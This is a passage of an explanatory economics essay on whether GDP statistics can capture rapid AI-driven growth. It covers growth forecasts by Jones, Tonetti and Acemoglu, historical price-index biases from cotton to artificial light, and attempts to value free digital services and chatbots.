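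That figure is very sensitive to the assumed elasticity. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, had used an elasticity of 0.5, at which the same automation of cognitive work raises GDP by 50 percent. At 0.75, GDP more than triples. In the version that Conversable Economist reports, AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises only 19 percent, which matches the formula with an elasticity of 0.2.

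The formula also treats people whose work is automated as idle. In the worked example above, they move to other sectors, and the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). The gain from free software is then 4 percent instead of 2. For cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3, the gain rises from 18 percent to 78 percent if all the people and resources released can do the remaining work equally well. Not all programmers would become good electricians, so the gain after the economy has had time to adjust should lie between these two figures, and 18 percent is a poor guide to it.

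#### The projected path

In the full model, workers can move, automation can spread, and automated research can speed up further automation. Jones and Tonetti run it in two ways.

In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector since 1950. Growth rises slowly from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. Over the next 75 years, the path looks the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of tasks forever.

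In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts at 4.2 percent growth, about twice the actual US rate, so its economy had already sped up before the forecast began.

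In his May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gave newer versions in which growth slowly reaches 3 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second. At 13 percent, output doubles in 5.7 years, so even an economy in which every machine improves like a computer would still grow too slowly for Christiano's four-year doubling.

### Acemoglu's forecast

Daron Acemoglu applies Hulten's theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He calculates the gain in productivity as the fraction of tasks that AI affects times the average cost saving on those tasks. Only about 5 percent of tasks will be profitable for AI to perform within ten years, as MIT Sloan summarises the estimate, and the average saving on them is about 14 percent. From these figures, Acemoglu concludes that AI will add no more than 0.66 percent to total factor productivity over the decade, or about 0.06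 of a point a year. Extra investment would bring the gain in GDP to about 1 percent.

The arithmetic is hard to fault, so critics have questioned the inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed several of them in 2024 and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reran the calculation using experiments on newer models, allowed for further progress, and estimated a gain of about 20 percent over ten years, roughly thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

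The theorem is meant for small changes, but that second estimate applies it to an average productivity gain of 175 percent on the affected tasks. Multiplying a gain that large by the tasks' share of the economy is exactly right only if the elasticity of substitution is 2. With an elasticity below one, the same gain would raise output by much less.

Acemoglu's estimate has a different gap. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* starts from the four channels through which Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity. His forecast covers two of them: AI taking over new tasks and AI helping people with theirs. It leaves out later improvement in tasks that machines already do. In Jones and Tonetti's accounts, nearly all the benefit of automation comes from that improvement, because the machine is barely cheaper than the worker when a firm first switches a task to it, and the gain builds up over the following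 decades. Leaving much of this out of a ten-year forecast is reasonable only if AI improves slowly during those ten years.

According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu acknowledged in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived sooner than expected but said that firms were still slow to use them in production. Slow adoption would keep the forecast accurate for now, but it would not justify treating the estimate as a limit on what AI can do.

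### Cotton in the Industrial Revolution

The British Industrial Revolution is a useful historical test because progress was rapid in cotton but patchy elsewhere. British cotton output grew about 13 percent a year in the 1780s, as spinning machines spread, and was still growing 5 or 6 percent a year in the early nineteenth century.

For a long time, historians thought the whole economy had taken off too. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, in *British Economic Growth* (1962), put national growth at about 2 percent a year between 1780 and 1801 and 3 percent between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, first separately and then together in *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992), lowered these estimates to less than 1.5 percent and just under 2 percent. Population was growing quickly, so output per person rose by only about half a percent a year or less.

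Much of the revision came from giving cotton less weight. Earlier indexes of industrial production had used cotton and a few other fast-growing industries to represent trades that left no good records. But cotton made up less than 3 percent of the value added by British industry in 1770. If it was about 1 percent of the whole economy in the 1780s, its growth of 13 percent added little more than a tenth of a percentage point to national growth.

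As cloth became cheaper, cotton's share of industrial value added rose to 17 percent in 1801 and 22 percent in 1831, largely because foreigners bought so much of it. Demand behaved as it does with an elasticity above one, so the weak-links argument does not fit cotton. The national figures stayed smooth because cotton started small and took half a century to become large. An AI industry that grew several-fold each year would not take that long.

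The revised figures also have critics. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992), argued that the estimates miss change in small workshops and in the work of women and children, and that "modern" and "traditional" industries were too entangled to measure separately. Javier Cuenca Esteban argued in 1994 that cotton prices had fallen faster than Crafts and Harley assumed, so real output had grown faster. Harley and Crafts disputed the price data. Peter Temin pointed out in 1997 that Britain exported many manufactures besides cotton, which would be odd if the other industries had stagnated.

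Temin's evidence is the hardest to reconcile with the view that progress was confined to a few sectors. But none of these objections would raise the estimate of national growth from 1 or 2 percent to anything like cotton's 13 percent. Britain's technological revolution barely showed in its total output for a generation, mostly because the rest of the economy was so much bigger.

### When no slow tasks remain

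All these arguments depend on something in the economy changing slowly. If unit costs fall tenfold in every sector instead of one, the elasticity drops out of the price-index formula, the price index falls to a tenth of its previous level, and output rises tenfold. A low elasticity therefore keeps aggregate output smooth only when the jump is limited to some tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) questions how much Jones and Tonetti's historical data can show about AI. The data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI, and a long record of machines that each did one job may be a poor guide to machines that can learn any job. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects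 AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Energy and other constraints would still limit growth, but a shortage of human labour would not.

The 2030 date is the weak part of this argument. It extends progress on cognitive benchmarks to physical work, based mainly on early results in robot dexterity. Self-driving cars are a warning, as Jones notes, because they were still spreading slowly twenty years after one won a desert race in 2005. New products could also bring new bottlenecks. But the logic doesn't depend on the date. Jones and Tonetti's own model explodes once machines can do every task, and then behaves like the economy of self-replicating robots.

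The model also implies that the last tasks matter most. With an elasticity of 0.3, making half the economy, measured by cost, infinitely productive raises output by 35 percent. Doing the same for 95 percent of the economy raises output to 3.6 times its original level, and going from 95 to 99 percent doubles it again. The weak links that keep GDP smooth in the early stages of automation would make it rise steeply near the end, so the early data would give forecasters almost no warning.

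## The case that price indexes miss new and better goods

Statisticians derive the quantities in the growth formula from price indexes, so an index that understates a fall in price also understates the rise in quantity. The case that smooth GDP is accurate takes those quantities as given. Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, argues that missing new and better products is a "first-order" problem, while out-of-date weights, which chain-weighting corrects, are only a "second-order" one.

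### From the shop shelf to the index

BLS produces most of the price indexes that BEA uses as deflators. The best known is the consumer price index (CPI), and Matsumoto and Stockburger (2025), in *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes*, explain how BLS builds it:

1. BLS chooses a sample of urban areas, then shops and service providers within them, then particular items on sale in each. Places and items with higher sales have a higher chance of selection where the data allow.
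2. Price collectors return regularly and record the price of exactly the same items.
3. BLS averages the price changes within each category, then combines the categories using household spending from two years earlier. The 2024 index used spending in 2022.
4. When an item disappears for good, the collector picks a replacement, and BLS decides how much of any price difference reflects a difference in quality.
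5. BLS replaces part of the sample every six months, so most of it turns over in four years.

Price indexes rely mainly on the "matched model" method, which tracks the prices of identical items over time. If the item has not changed, any change in its price is inflation or deflation. *How Government Statistics Adjust for Potential Biases from Quality Change* (Groshen, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that BLS found a match for 73 percent of CPI items in the year to November 2014. Another 22 percent were temporarily missing, like swimsuits in Milwaukee in December, and 5 percent had permanently disappeared. BLS found a close substitute for three-fifths of the items that disappeared, which left about 2 percent of the sample needing a quality adjustment.

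New products mostly enter the price index when BLS refreshes the sample. An electric bicycle can enter this way because it fits into an existing category, but a smartwatch was harder to add because it did not fit neatly into any category.

### The gain before the first recorded price

In 1940 the economist John Hicks worked out how a price index should treat a product that did not exist last year. The index should set the product's price for last year at its "reservation price", the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it. The index then treats the launch as a price cut from the reservation price to the launch price.

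Suppose nobody would pay 150 dollars for a new gadget, and each 10-dollar cut below that brings in another million buyers a year. At 100 dollars, 5 million people buy it and spend 500 million dollars. Many of them would have paid more, and their consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, comes to 125 million dollars. How much of that gain reaches the index depends on when BLS starts following the price:

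- If the gadget launches at 140 dollars and BLS follows it down to 100 with up-to-date weights, the index captures 120 million of the 125 million.
- If BLS adds the gadget only after the price has reached 100, the index captures none of the gain.
- If the gadget launches at 100, the index captures none of the gain, however quickly BLS acts.

Jack Triplett called the error from adding a product to a price index late "new introduction bias". It usually makes inflation look too high, but it would make inflation look too low if the product became more expensive after its launch.

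BEA counts the 500 million dollars of spending in nominal GDP from the first sale. It deflates that spending with the index for some existing category, so real GDP treats the gadget as 500 million dollars' worth of things people could already buy. A chained index counts the consumer surplus people gain when an existing product gets cheaper, as it does for the 120 million dollars in the first case. It leaves out the same gain here only because the gain arrived with the product's launch, which weakens the objection that GDP measures market value and should exclude consumer surplus.

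### Mobile phones and breakfast cereal

US companies began selling mobile phone service in 1983, and about 42 million phones were in use by the end of 1996, but the BLS did not add the service to the CPI until 1998. *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI* (Hausman 1999) recalculates the official index for telecommunications services to correct for this omission. The official index rose about 1 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, while the corrected index in the paper's 1997 draft fell about 1.3 percent a year, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. The published version lowered the estimated bias to between 0.8 and 1.9 points.

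Hausman valued the gain to consumers from mobile phones at more than 50 billion dollars a year in 1994 (about 0.7 percent of US GDP) and 111 billion in 1999 (about 1.2 percent). Even if these estimates are right, the statistics missed only about a tenth of a percentage point of annual growth in the late 1990s from one of the most successful consumer products of the century.

The cereal estimate is more controversial. *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman 1996) used supermarket data to estimate demand for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989. The estimated reservation price, at which demand would fall to zero, was about twice the actual price. Extending the result to other new brands, Hausman concluded that the CPI for cereal might be 25 percent too high, or 20 percent after allowing for General Mills' ability to charge more for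 its other cereals.

In a comment printed with Hausman's chapter, the economist Timothy Bresnahan explained how the method could exaggerate the gain. Hausman compared price movements in different cities to separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. This works only if demand for a brand does not rise or fall in every city at once. A national advertising campaign, for example, could raise sales and prices together, making buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. The estimates of their willingness to pay and of the reservation price would then be too high.

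Groshen and colleagues, who ran or worked at BLS and BEA, find it hard to believe that a new flavour of Cheerios could matter so much. They also note that a National Research Council expert committee advised BLS against adopting the method.

Hausman later proposed a cruder formula, meant as a lower bound, which replaces the estimated demand curve with a straight line:

$$\text{consumer surplus} \approx \frac{0.5 \times \text{spending}}{\alpha}$$

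Here α is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in sales when the price rises 1 percent. For the gadget at 100 dollars, α is 2, so the surplus is a quarter of the spending. The formula is easier to use, but it does not answer Bresnahan's objection, because it still requires an estimate of α. If α is really 4, the surplus is half as large.

Hausman's better argument is based on what companies spend to launch products. A cereal company spends 20 to 40 million dollars on advertising and promotion in a new brand's first year. It can earn this back only by charging more than the cereal costs to make, which is possible only if some buyers do not regard other brands as perfect substitutes. With a straight-line demand curve, consumer surplus is half the profit before launch costs, so a brand that recovers 40 million dollars gives its buyers at least 20 million dollars of extra value.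 This is a good reason to think the gain from a successful new product is greater than zero, but it does not support a figure as high as 25 percent.

Economists have since looked for other ways to apply Hicks's idea to scanner data, in which products constantly appear and disappear. In *Estimating the Benefits and Costs of New and Disappearing Products*, Diewert and Feenstra (2017) treat this turnover as a major challenge for statistical agencies.

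### Better versions of old products

Much innovation arrives as an improved version of something already on sale. If the old version disappears, BLS has to compare two different products.

The overlap method estimates the difference in quality between an old and a new version of a product from their prices in a month when both are available. Suppose the old laptop costs 1,000 dollars and the new one 1,200. BLS treats the new laptop as 1.2 times as good, and if its price drops to 1,140 the next month, the index falls 5 percent. This is right if buyers consider the improvement worth 200 dollars. But suppose the new laptop is twice as good and also costs 1,000. BLS then treats the two as equal in quality, and the index does not move, although the price of performance has halved. Hausman gives the example of Windows 95, which entered the CPI with no quality adjustment even though it did much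 more than the software it replaced.

The overlap method can also hide inflation. *New Products and the U.S. Consumer Price Index* notes that manufacturers often raise prices when they bring out new models. If a clothing company restyles a $50 shirt and charges $60, the method counts the extra $10 as higher quality.

Hedonic regression can instead put a price on each feature. Suppose the regression shows that 100 gigabytes of storage adds 50 dollars to the price of a phone. BLS then replaces a 500-dollar phone in its sample with one that costs 550 dollars and has 200 gigabytes more storage. The extra storage is worth 100 dollars, so the adjusted price is 450 dollars and the index shows a 10 percent fall, even though the sticker price rose 10 percent.

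Now suppose the replacement is also the first phone with a camera. No earlier model had one, so the regression contains no price for it, and the index still falls only 10 percent. BLS therefore considers the method unsuitable where new features appear often, and Groshen and colleagues name the smartphone as an example. The method also requires observable features and a competitive market. Without competition, the estimated value of a feature includes the seller's profit margin. Hausman thinks markets are seldom competitive in this sense and rejects hedonic regression for this purpose.

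For cars, BLS instead adds a markup to the manufacturer's cost of the new features and subtracts the result from the price. This misses any improvement that costs the maker nothing.

Excluding housing, all these adjustments together lower measured CPI inflation by a surprisingly small 0.04 percentage points a year, according to a 2021 BLS study that Matsumoto and Stockburger cite. The effect could be small because quality hardly changes or because BLS catches little of the change, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

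### Microprocessors at a fixed list price

The matched-model method can fail even when no product disappears. Suppose a company always sells a chip for 300 dollars, and each year launches another 300-dollar chip that is 40 percent faster than the last. An index that tracks the price of each chip stays flat, while the price of computing performance falls 29 percent a year.

David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015) that the official producer price index understated how fast US microprocessor prices were falling once quality was taken into account. Intel used to cut the list price of an old chip when a faster one arrived, but it largely stopped in the 2000s. The index follows individual chips, so it began falling much more slowly. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel used a hedonic regression to compare chips soon after launch, when their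 prices were more likely to reflect their performance. They found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 40 percent a year between 2009 and 2013, while the official index fell about 6 percent.

Their estimate relies on Intel's published list prices, but large computer makers may have negotiated discounts that changed over time. Groshen and colleagues report that BLS had not adopted the study's type of hedonic index because of its restrictive assumptions. The official index may also no longer have the same flaw, since BLS economists published a hedonic method for microprocessors in 2018.

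The effect on GDP is smaller than the gap between 40 and 6 percent implies, because a chip inside a computer is an intermediate input. If the computer price index is correct, an error in the chip index credits the chip maker's productivity growth to the computer maker but does not change total GDP. The error affects GDP directly only for chips that are traded internationally or sold as final products.

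### New producers replacing old ones

When a product vanishes and its replacement is too different to compare, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) often assumes that the old product's price would have changed like those of similar products still on sale. These cases are common. In 1997, BLS based only about a third of its quality adjustments (other than for rent) on direct information about the products and used indirect methods for the rest.

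*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud, Timo Boppart, Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li, argues that estimating the price changes of discontinued products from those of surviving products creates a bias. Products often vanish because a new producer has introduced something better or cheaper, and surviving products are the ones that did not face such a rival. Their prices therefore reflect little of the improvement.

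The study infers that improvement from market shares. If newcomers offer better value, buyers switch to them and the survivors lose share:

$$\text{missing growth} = \frac{1}{\sigma - 1}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{survivors' share before}}{\text{survivors' share after}}\right)$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between products. If buyers switch easily (a high σ), a product with even a slight advantage gains a large share, so a given loss of share implies less missing growth. Suppose the survivors' share falls from 100 to 98 percent in a year. The missing growth is about 0.7 percentage points if σ is 4, the study's main assumption, and 1 point if σ is 3.

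Aghion and his coauthors had no record of every product, so they tracked business premises instead, treating each new factory, shop or restaurant as a new producer. In US data for 1983 to 2013, they found about half a percentage point of missing growth a year, mostly from hotels and restaurants rather than manufacturing.

That pattern raises some doubt about the method. A restaurant chain that opens in a growing suburb gains market share whether or not its food is better value. A new hotel may win customers by being nearer to them, which is a real benefit but not what most people mean by technological progress. The missing growth also did not speed up much after 2005, so it does not explain why measured productivity growth slowed.

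### Light since 1800

The largest known error in a price index concerns artificial light. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how the economist William Nordhaus burned 9 kilograms of wood, and then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light from each with a Minolta meter. Combining such measurements with historical fuel prices gives the cost of a fixed amount of light from ancient times to the 1990s.

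An ordinary price index follows the prices of candles, lamp oil, gas and electricity, and links each new fuel in when people switch to it. It misses that a dollar's worth of electricity gives far more light than a dollar's worth of candles. Nordhaus, in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, found that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 over almost two centuries, beginning in the early 1800s. The error averaged nearly 4 percent a year.

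A separate study of Britain, *Seven centuries of energy services*, also found that the price of lighting fell, to less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 level by 2000. The average person was by then using 6,500 times as much light as in 1800.

Nordhaus suggested that output and wages might have grown far faster than official records show. But light is an unusually favourable case, because its output can be measured in a physical unit and few other products have improved so much. Light is also a small part of the economy. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent a steady 0.72 percent of GDP on light for 300 years. At that share, correcting even a 1,600-fold error would raise today's output by only about 5 percent, or less than 0.03 percentage points a year since 1800.

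The British figures do not fit a constant share of income spent on light. If use rose 6,500-fold while the price fell to one three-thousandth, spending per person only about doubled while income per person rose 15-fold, so light's share of income fell by about 85 percent. Concluding from this one product that most growth has gone unmeasured requires assuming that similar errors affect a large part of the economy.

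### The Boskin estimate and later ones

The best-known estimate of the total error comes from *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a report to the US Senate by a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin. It estimated that the CPI overstated increases in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. The Senate Finance Committee's print of the findings gives a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6 points. The report mattered to the government because Social Security payments rise with the CPI.

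Adding 1.1 points to today's GDP growth would be a mistake. Only 0.6 points of the estimate came from new products and quality change. Most of the rest came from buyers switching to cheaper alternatives, and BEA's chained weights already account for much of that switching in GDP. In 1999 BLS also adopted an averaging formula that allows for switching between similar items, and it now adjusts more categories for quality than it did in 1996. In 2003 the economists David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd put the total bias at 0.87 points, with 0.37 from new products and quality.

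An article in The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought BLS might be overestimating improvements in quality, possibly by as much as the commission thought it was underestimating them.

Groshen and colleagues translated the later estimates into GDP. They multiplied the bias in each price index by the product's share of GDP:

| Effect on annual real GDP growth (percentage points) | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 |
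|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.26 |
| Information technology bought as investment | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Total | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.41 |

The bias in computer prices rose from 8 to 12 percentage points a year, but spending on computers fell from 1.0 to 0.4 percent of GDP. Among the consumer products named, medical services accounted for the largest understatement of growth, 0.09 percentage points in 2015. Health spending was 17.5 percent of GDP, and prices do not reflect some improvements in medicine, such as longer survival after a heart attack.

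The total is very stable, partly because of the method. For consumer products, Groshen and colleagues applied the same bias estimates, most of them from 2003, to all four years and changed only the spending shares. If BLS had become worse at measuring some product between 2000 and 2015, the table would not show it.

### A steady error and a missing jump

A steady bias of 0.4 percentage points slightly understates growth each year. It would hardly affect Christiano's test, because an economy that truly doubled in four years would appear to take about 4.1 years.

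Missing a product's launch can instead keep the gain from it out of measured growth permanently. If an economy normally grows 2 percent a year and a new product makes people 10 percent better off in the third year, true growth over five years is 2, 2, 12, 2 and 2 percent. If the whole gain comes between the reservation price and the first recorded price, measured growth is 2 percent in all five years. The gain doesn't appear in later years either, because BLS adds the product at its current price and follows it from there.

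Spread over 20 years, that missing 10 percent averages about half a point a year, close to Groshen and colleagues' total. An estimate of average bias can therefore be the same whether the statistics miss a little every year or a great deal in one year. This matters little for past consumer products, because none was worth close to 10 percent of the economy in a single year, and even mobile phones took more than a decade to reach 1 percent.

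### Software and AI subscriptions

Software already poses most of these problems. Groshen and colleagues report that the software deflator overstated price growth by 1.4 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 0.9 points from 2004 to 2014. Software that companies write for their own use isn't sold, so it has no price, and BEA deflates it partly with an index of the cost of programmers and other inputs. If AI lets a programmer write twice as much software for the same salary, that part of the deflator does not fall, and the extra software does not appear in real output.

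The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) can track the price of an AI subscription as it would that of any other service. The closest precedent is the mobile phone plan. Once phone plans were in the CPI, BLS tried to price the same plans each time, adjust for measurable changes in what they offered, and replace those that had lost significant market share. An AI subscription's usage limits are as easy to count as a phone plan's minutes, but improvements in the model's answers are harder to measure. If a subscription stays at 20 dollars a month while its model improves, the price BLS compares from one period to the next does not change.

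Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect ordinary deflators to miss many such improvements. Businesses' spending on AI is also hard to identify, because surveys usually combine it with other software spending and statistical agencies were not collecting data on which AI services firms bought. The 2025 international standard for national accounts lists AI as a separate type of software, but listing it separately doesn't solve the problem of adjusting its price for quality.

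Even a price index designed for AI can miss the value of new abilities. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, follow the cheapest model at each level of performance and add a new level only in the month after it first appears. Their index can show how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper, but it leaves out the value of first having that ability.

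## Free digital services and the attempts to value them

Price indexes track what people pay, so they miss free services. According to figures that Coyle and Poquiz cite, ChatGPT had roughly 400 million weekly users in May 2025 but only about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan, so more than 95 percent of its users paid nothing.

Economists have tried to fill this gap in two main ways. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments to find the least money people would accept to give up a service. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) treats free content as something users receive in exchange for watching advertisements, and values it at what it costs to produce.

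### Why free services barely change GDP

GDP values a service at its price, so a free service counts as zero, however many people use it. The companies that provide free services earn money, largely from advertising, but most of that income cancels out in GDP because advertising is subtracted as an expense of the businesses that buy it.

If a free recipe website sells the baker an advertisement for 1 dollar, the website's value added rises by 1 dollar and the baker's falls by the same amount, because the advertisement is an intermediate input, like the flour. The loaf still sells for 3 dollars, so GDP stays at 3 dollars. If the baker raises the price to 4 dollars to cover the advertisement, nominal GDP rises, but the price index removes the increase from real GDP. An advertisement sold to a foreign company adds to GDP as an export.

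A free product can lower measured output when it replaces a paid one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate this with a phone that gains a camera. Suppose a household spends 200 dollars on a camera and 300 dollars on a phone one year, and the next year a 300-dollar phone includes an equally good camera. Spending on the two falls by 200 dollars, although the household still has both.

The fall in total GDP need not last, because the household can spend the 200 dollars on something else. GDP then returns to where it was, and the household has 200 dollars' worth of extra goods that the statistics count as a replacement for the camera. An accurate quality adjustment to the price of the phone would correct this. The correction is harder when the replacement is a separate free app, as when WhatsApp replaced paid text messages.

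### Work that moves into the home

GDP also leaves out most unpaid work at home. It includes the cook's work when a household eats at a restaurant, but not when someone in the household makes the same meal. AI can take other services out of GDP in a similar way. If someone who used to pay a translator 200 dollars for a document gets an equally good translation from a free chatbot, the translation is no longer counted in GDP, even though the document still gets translated. The same happens when people ask a free chatbot for advice they would once have bought from a tax adviser.

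The United States already publishes a satellite account for household production, which supplements headline GDP without changing it. But such accounts value unpaid work by the hours people spend on it, and Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that this method fails when AI replaces human effort. If a chatbot cuts a family's paperwork from five hours to one, an hours-based account shows an 80 percent fall in production, although the family completed the same paperwork.

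*The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* reports, from household browsing records, that households that use ChatGPT do more leisure browsing. They may be finishing chores faster and spending the saved time online, or ChatGPT may be making leisure browsing more enjoyable. GDP would not include the benefit in either case.

### Paying people to give up Facebook

GDP-B is GDP plus the benefits of new and free goods. To estimate these benefits for Facebook, Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited 2,885 US users in 2016 and 2017 and asked each of them to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment. They randomly assigned each person one of twelve payments between $1 and $1,000. They carried out the choice for one participant in 200 and checked remotely that the people they paid stayed off Facebook for 30 days. Because any choice could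 be carried out, nobody stood to gain by exaggerating.

The median user would need an estimated 42.17 dollars to give up Facebook for a month, or about 506 dollars a year, based on the share of people who refused each payment. A user who has had enough of a free service may gain nothing from one more minute on it but would still lose something if the whole service were gone, and the experiment measures that loss.

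The simpler way to turn this value into a growth rate is to add it to national income:

$$T = \text{nominal GDP} + m \times N$$

Here T is total income, m is the yearly payment the median user would need to give up Facebook, and N is the number of users. In 2003, before Facebook launched, total income equaled GDP, at 11.51 trillion dollars. By 2017, 202 million users at 506 dollars each added 102 billion dollars to a GDP of 19.39 trillion. After removing inflation, total income grew 29.50 percent over the 14 years and GDP grew 28.82 percent, a difference of 0.68 percentage points, or about 0.05 a year.

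The second way requires a reservation price for 2003, when the 2017 version of Facebook did not exist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the responses to payments of $10 to $100 and extended it to the point where no one would keep Facebook. That gave a reservation price of $2,152 a year at 2003 prices, or about $2,790 at 2017 prices. They counted half the gap between $2,790 and $506 as each user's gain, or $1,143 per user and $231 billion in total. This adds 1.54 percentage points to growth over the period, or 0.11 points a year.

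The second method is very sensitive to the reservation price:

| Method | Reservation price (2003 dollars a year) | Annual growth, 2003–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Official real GDP | none | 1.83% |
| Total income | none | 1.87% |
| Twice the median value | 780 | 1.84% |
| Line through payments of $10 to $100 | 2,152 | 1.91% |
| Line through all payments | 8,126 | 2.20% |

The gain in the fourth row of the table is 0.08 points instead of 0.11 because the table shows compound growth. The experiment doesn't show which reservation price is right, because more than a fifth of participants valued Facebook at over 1,000 dollars a month, which was above the highest payment offered. The total-income figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a guess at the reservation price.

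#### WhatsApp, maps and cameras

In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) valued eight services using 426 participants at a Dutch university. They enforced the choices by having selected participants change their passwords to a random code, which stayed in a sealed envelope for the month.

| Service | Median value per month |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp | €535.73 |
| Facebook | €96.80 |
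| Digital maps | €59.16 |
| Instagram | €6.79 |
| Snapchat | €2.17 |
| LinkedIn | €1.52 |
| Skype | €0.18 |
| Twitter | €0.00 |

The WhatsApp figure is higher than the largest payment in the experiment, 500 euros, so it is extrapolated from the fitted curve. Participants said they needed WhatsApp because everyone they knew used it. If everyone lost it at once, they could move to another app together, and each person would lose much less. Skype's value was low, even though 71 percent of participants used it, because other apps also offered video calls and losing Skype alone hardly mattered. Adding up the values of separate services can therefore make the total too high or too low.

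The 2022 version's growth estimates for the Netherlands are also about four times too high. It reports that WhatsApp, with 10 million users, would add 4.1 percentage points a year to growth. But 10 million users at 536 euros a month come to 64 billion euros a year, which is about 9 percent of Dutch GDP in 2017, or about 1 percentage point a year when spread over nine years. The calculation appears to have compared a full year's value with a single quarter's GDP.

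In a separate experiment, 213 Dutch students named the smallest payment they would accept to let researchers seal their smartphone cameras with tape for a month. The median was about 68 euros, though the cameras in leading phones cost only 20 to 35 dollars to make. The abstract of the 2023 manuscript reports that this value would add 0.63 points a year to growth, but the manuscript's worked calculation gives 0.21.

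### What chatbots are worth to their users

The same team has applied the method to AI chatbots, but without real payments. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked US users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a payment between 1 and 500 dollars. The surveys had 1,491 usable responses in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. The team multiplied the mean monthly value by the number of adult users and by twelve to get the yearly total.

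Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus from AI in 2024 at 97 billion dollars, compared with about 7 billion dollars of US revenue for the main AI companies. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their estimate.

| Period | Users (millions) | Mean value per month | Median value per month | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82.3 | $98 | about $3 | $97 billion |
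| July 2025 | 98.8 | $98 | $3.39 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115.3 | $124.50 | $11.48 | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest estimate, 183 billion dollars in July 2026. That is 58 percent more than a year earlier and equal to about 0.6 percent of US GDP. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so the latest increase came from new users.

The totals depend heavily on a small group of users. In March 2026, half of users would have given up chatbots for a month for $11.48, while 12 percent would not have done so for $500. Counted at $500 each, those 12 percent account for about $60 of the $124.50 mean. The Facebook study used the median to keep extreme answers from dominating. Measured by the median, chatbots were worth about $16 billion a year in March 2026, compared with $102 billion for Facebook in 2017.

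Answers to hypothetical questions are also less reliable than choices with money at stake. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that any bias should be similar in each survey, which would make the change over time more trustworthy than the level. Their argument is reasonable, but the mean rose 27 percent between the two surveys while the median more than tripled, so the size of the change is also unclear.

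Adding the whole surplus to GDP would also count some of it twice. Nearly half of the respondents in March 2026 used AI for work. If a chatbot helps an employee finish more reports, GDP may already include the gain through the employer's sales.

Other problems make the estimate too low. It counts everyone who refused 500 dollars as valuing chatbots at exactly that amount, and respondents may have forgotten about AI inside other products, such as search engines. People might also need more than twelve times the monthly payment to go without chatbots for a year. In hypothetical surveys about Facebook, however, respondents valued a year of access at only about ten times as much as a month.

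### Valuing free content at cost

Nakamura and colleagues treat free content as barter. In the recipe example, the household gets 1 dollar's worth of recipes in exchange for 1 dollar's worth of attention to the advertisement. The recipes count as household consumption, so GDP rises from 3 dollars to 4.

Nakamura and colleagues estimate how much faster US real GDP would have grown with free content included:

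| Period | Addition to annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1929–1995 | 0.04 |
| 1995–2022 | 0.09 |
| 2022–2025 | 0.22 |

They think the internet probably caused the first acceleration and AI the second. *Measuring the "Free" Digital Economy within the GDP and Productivity Accounts*, an earlier study that used a similar method, found that including free content raised annual growth from 1.42 to 1.53 percent between 2005 and 2015. The gain would have been larger if free print content, such as newspapers, had not declined as digital content grew.

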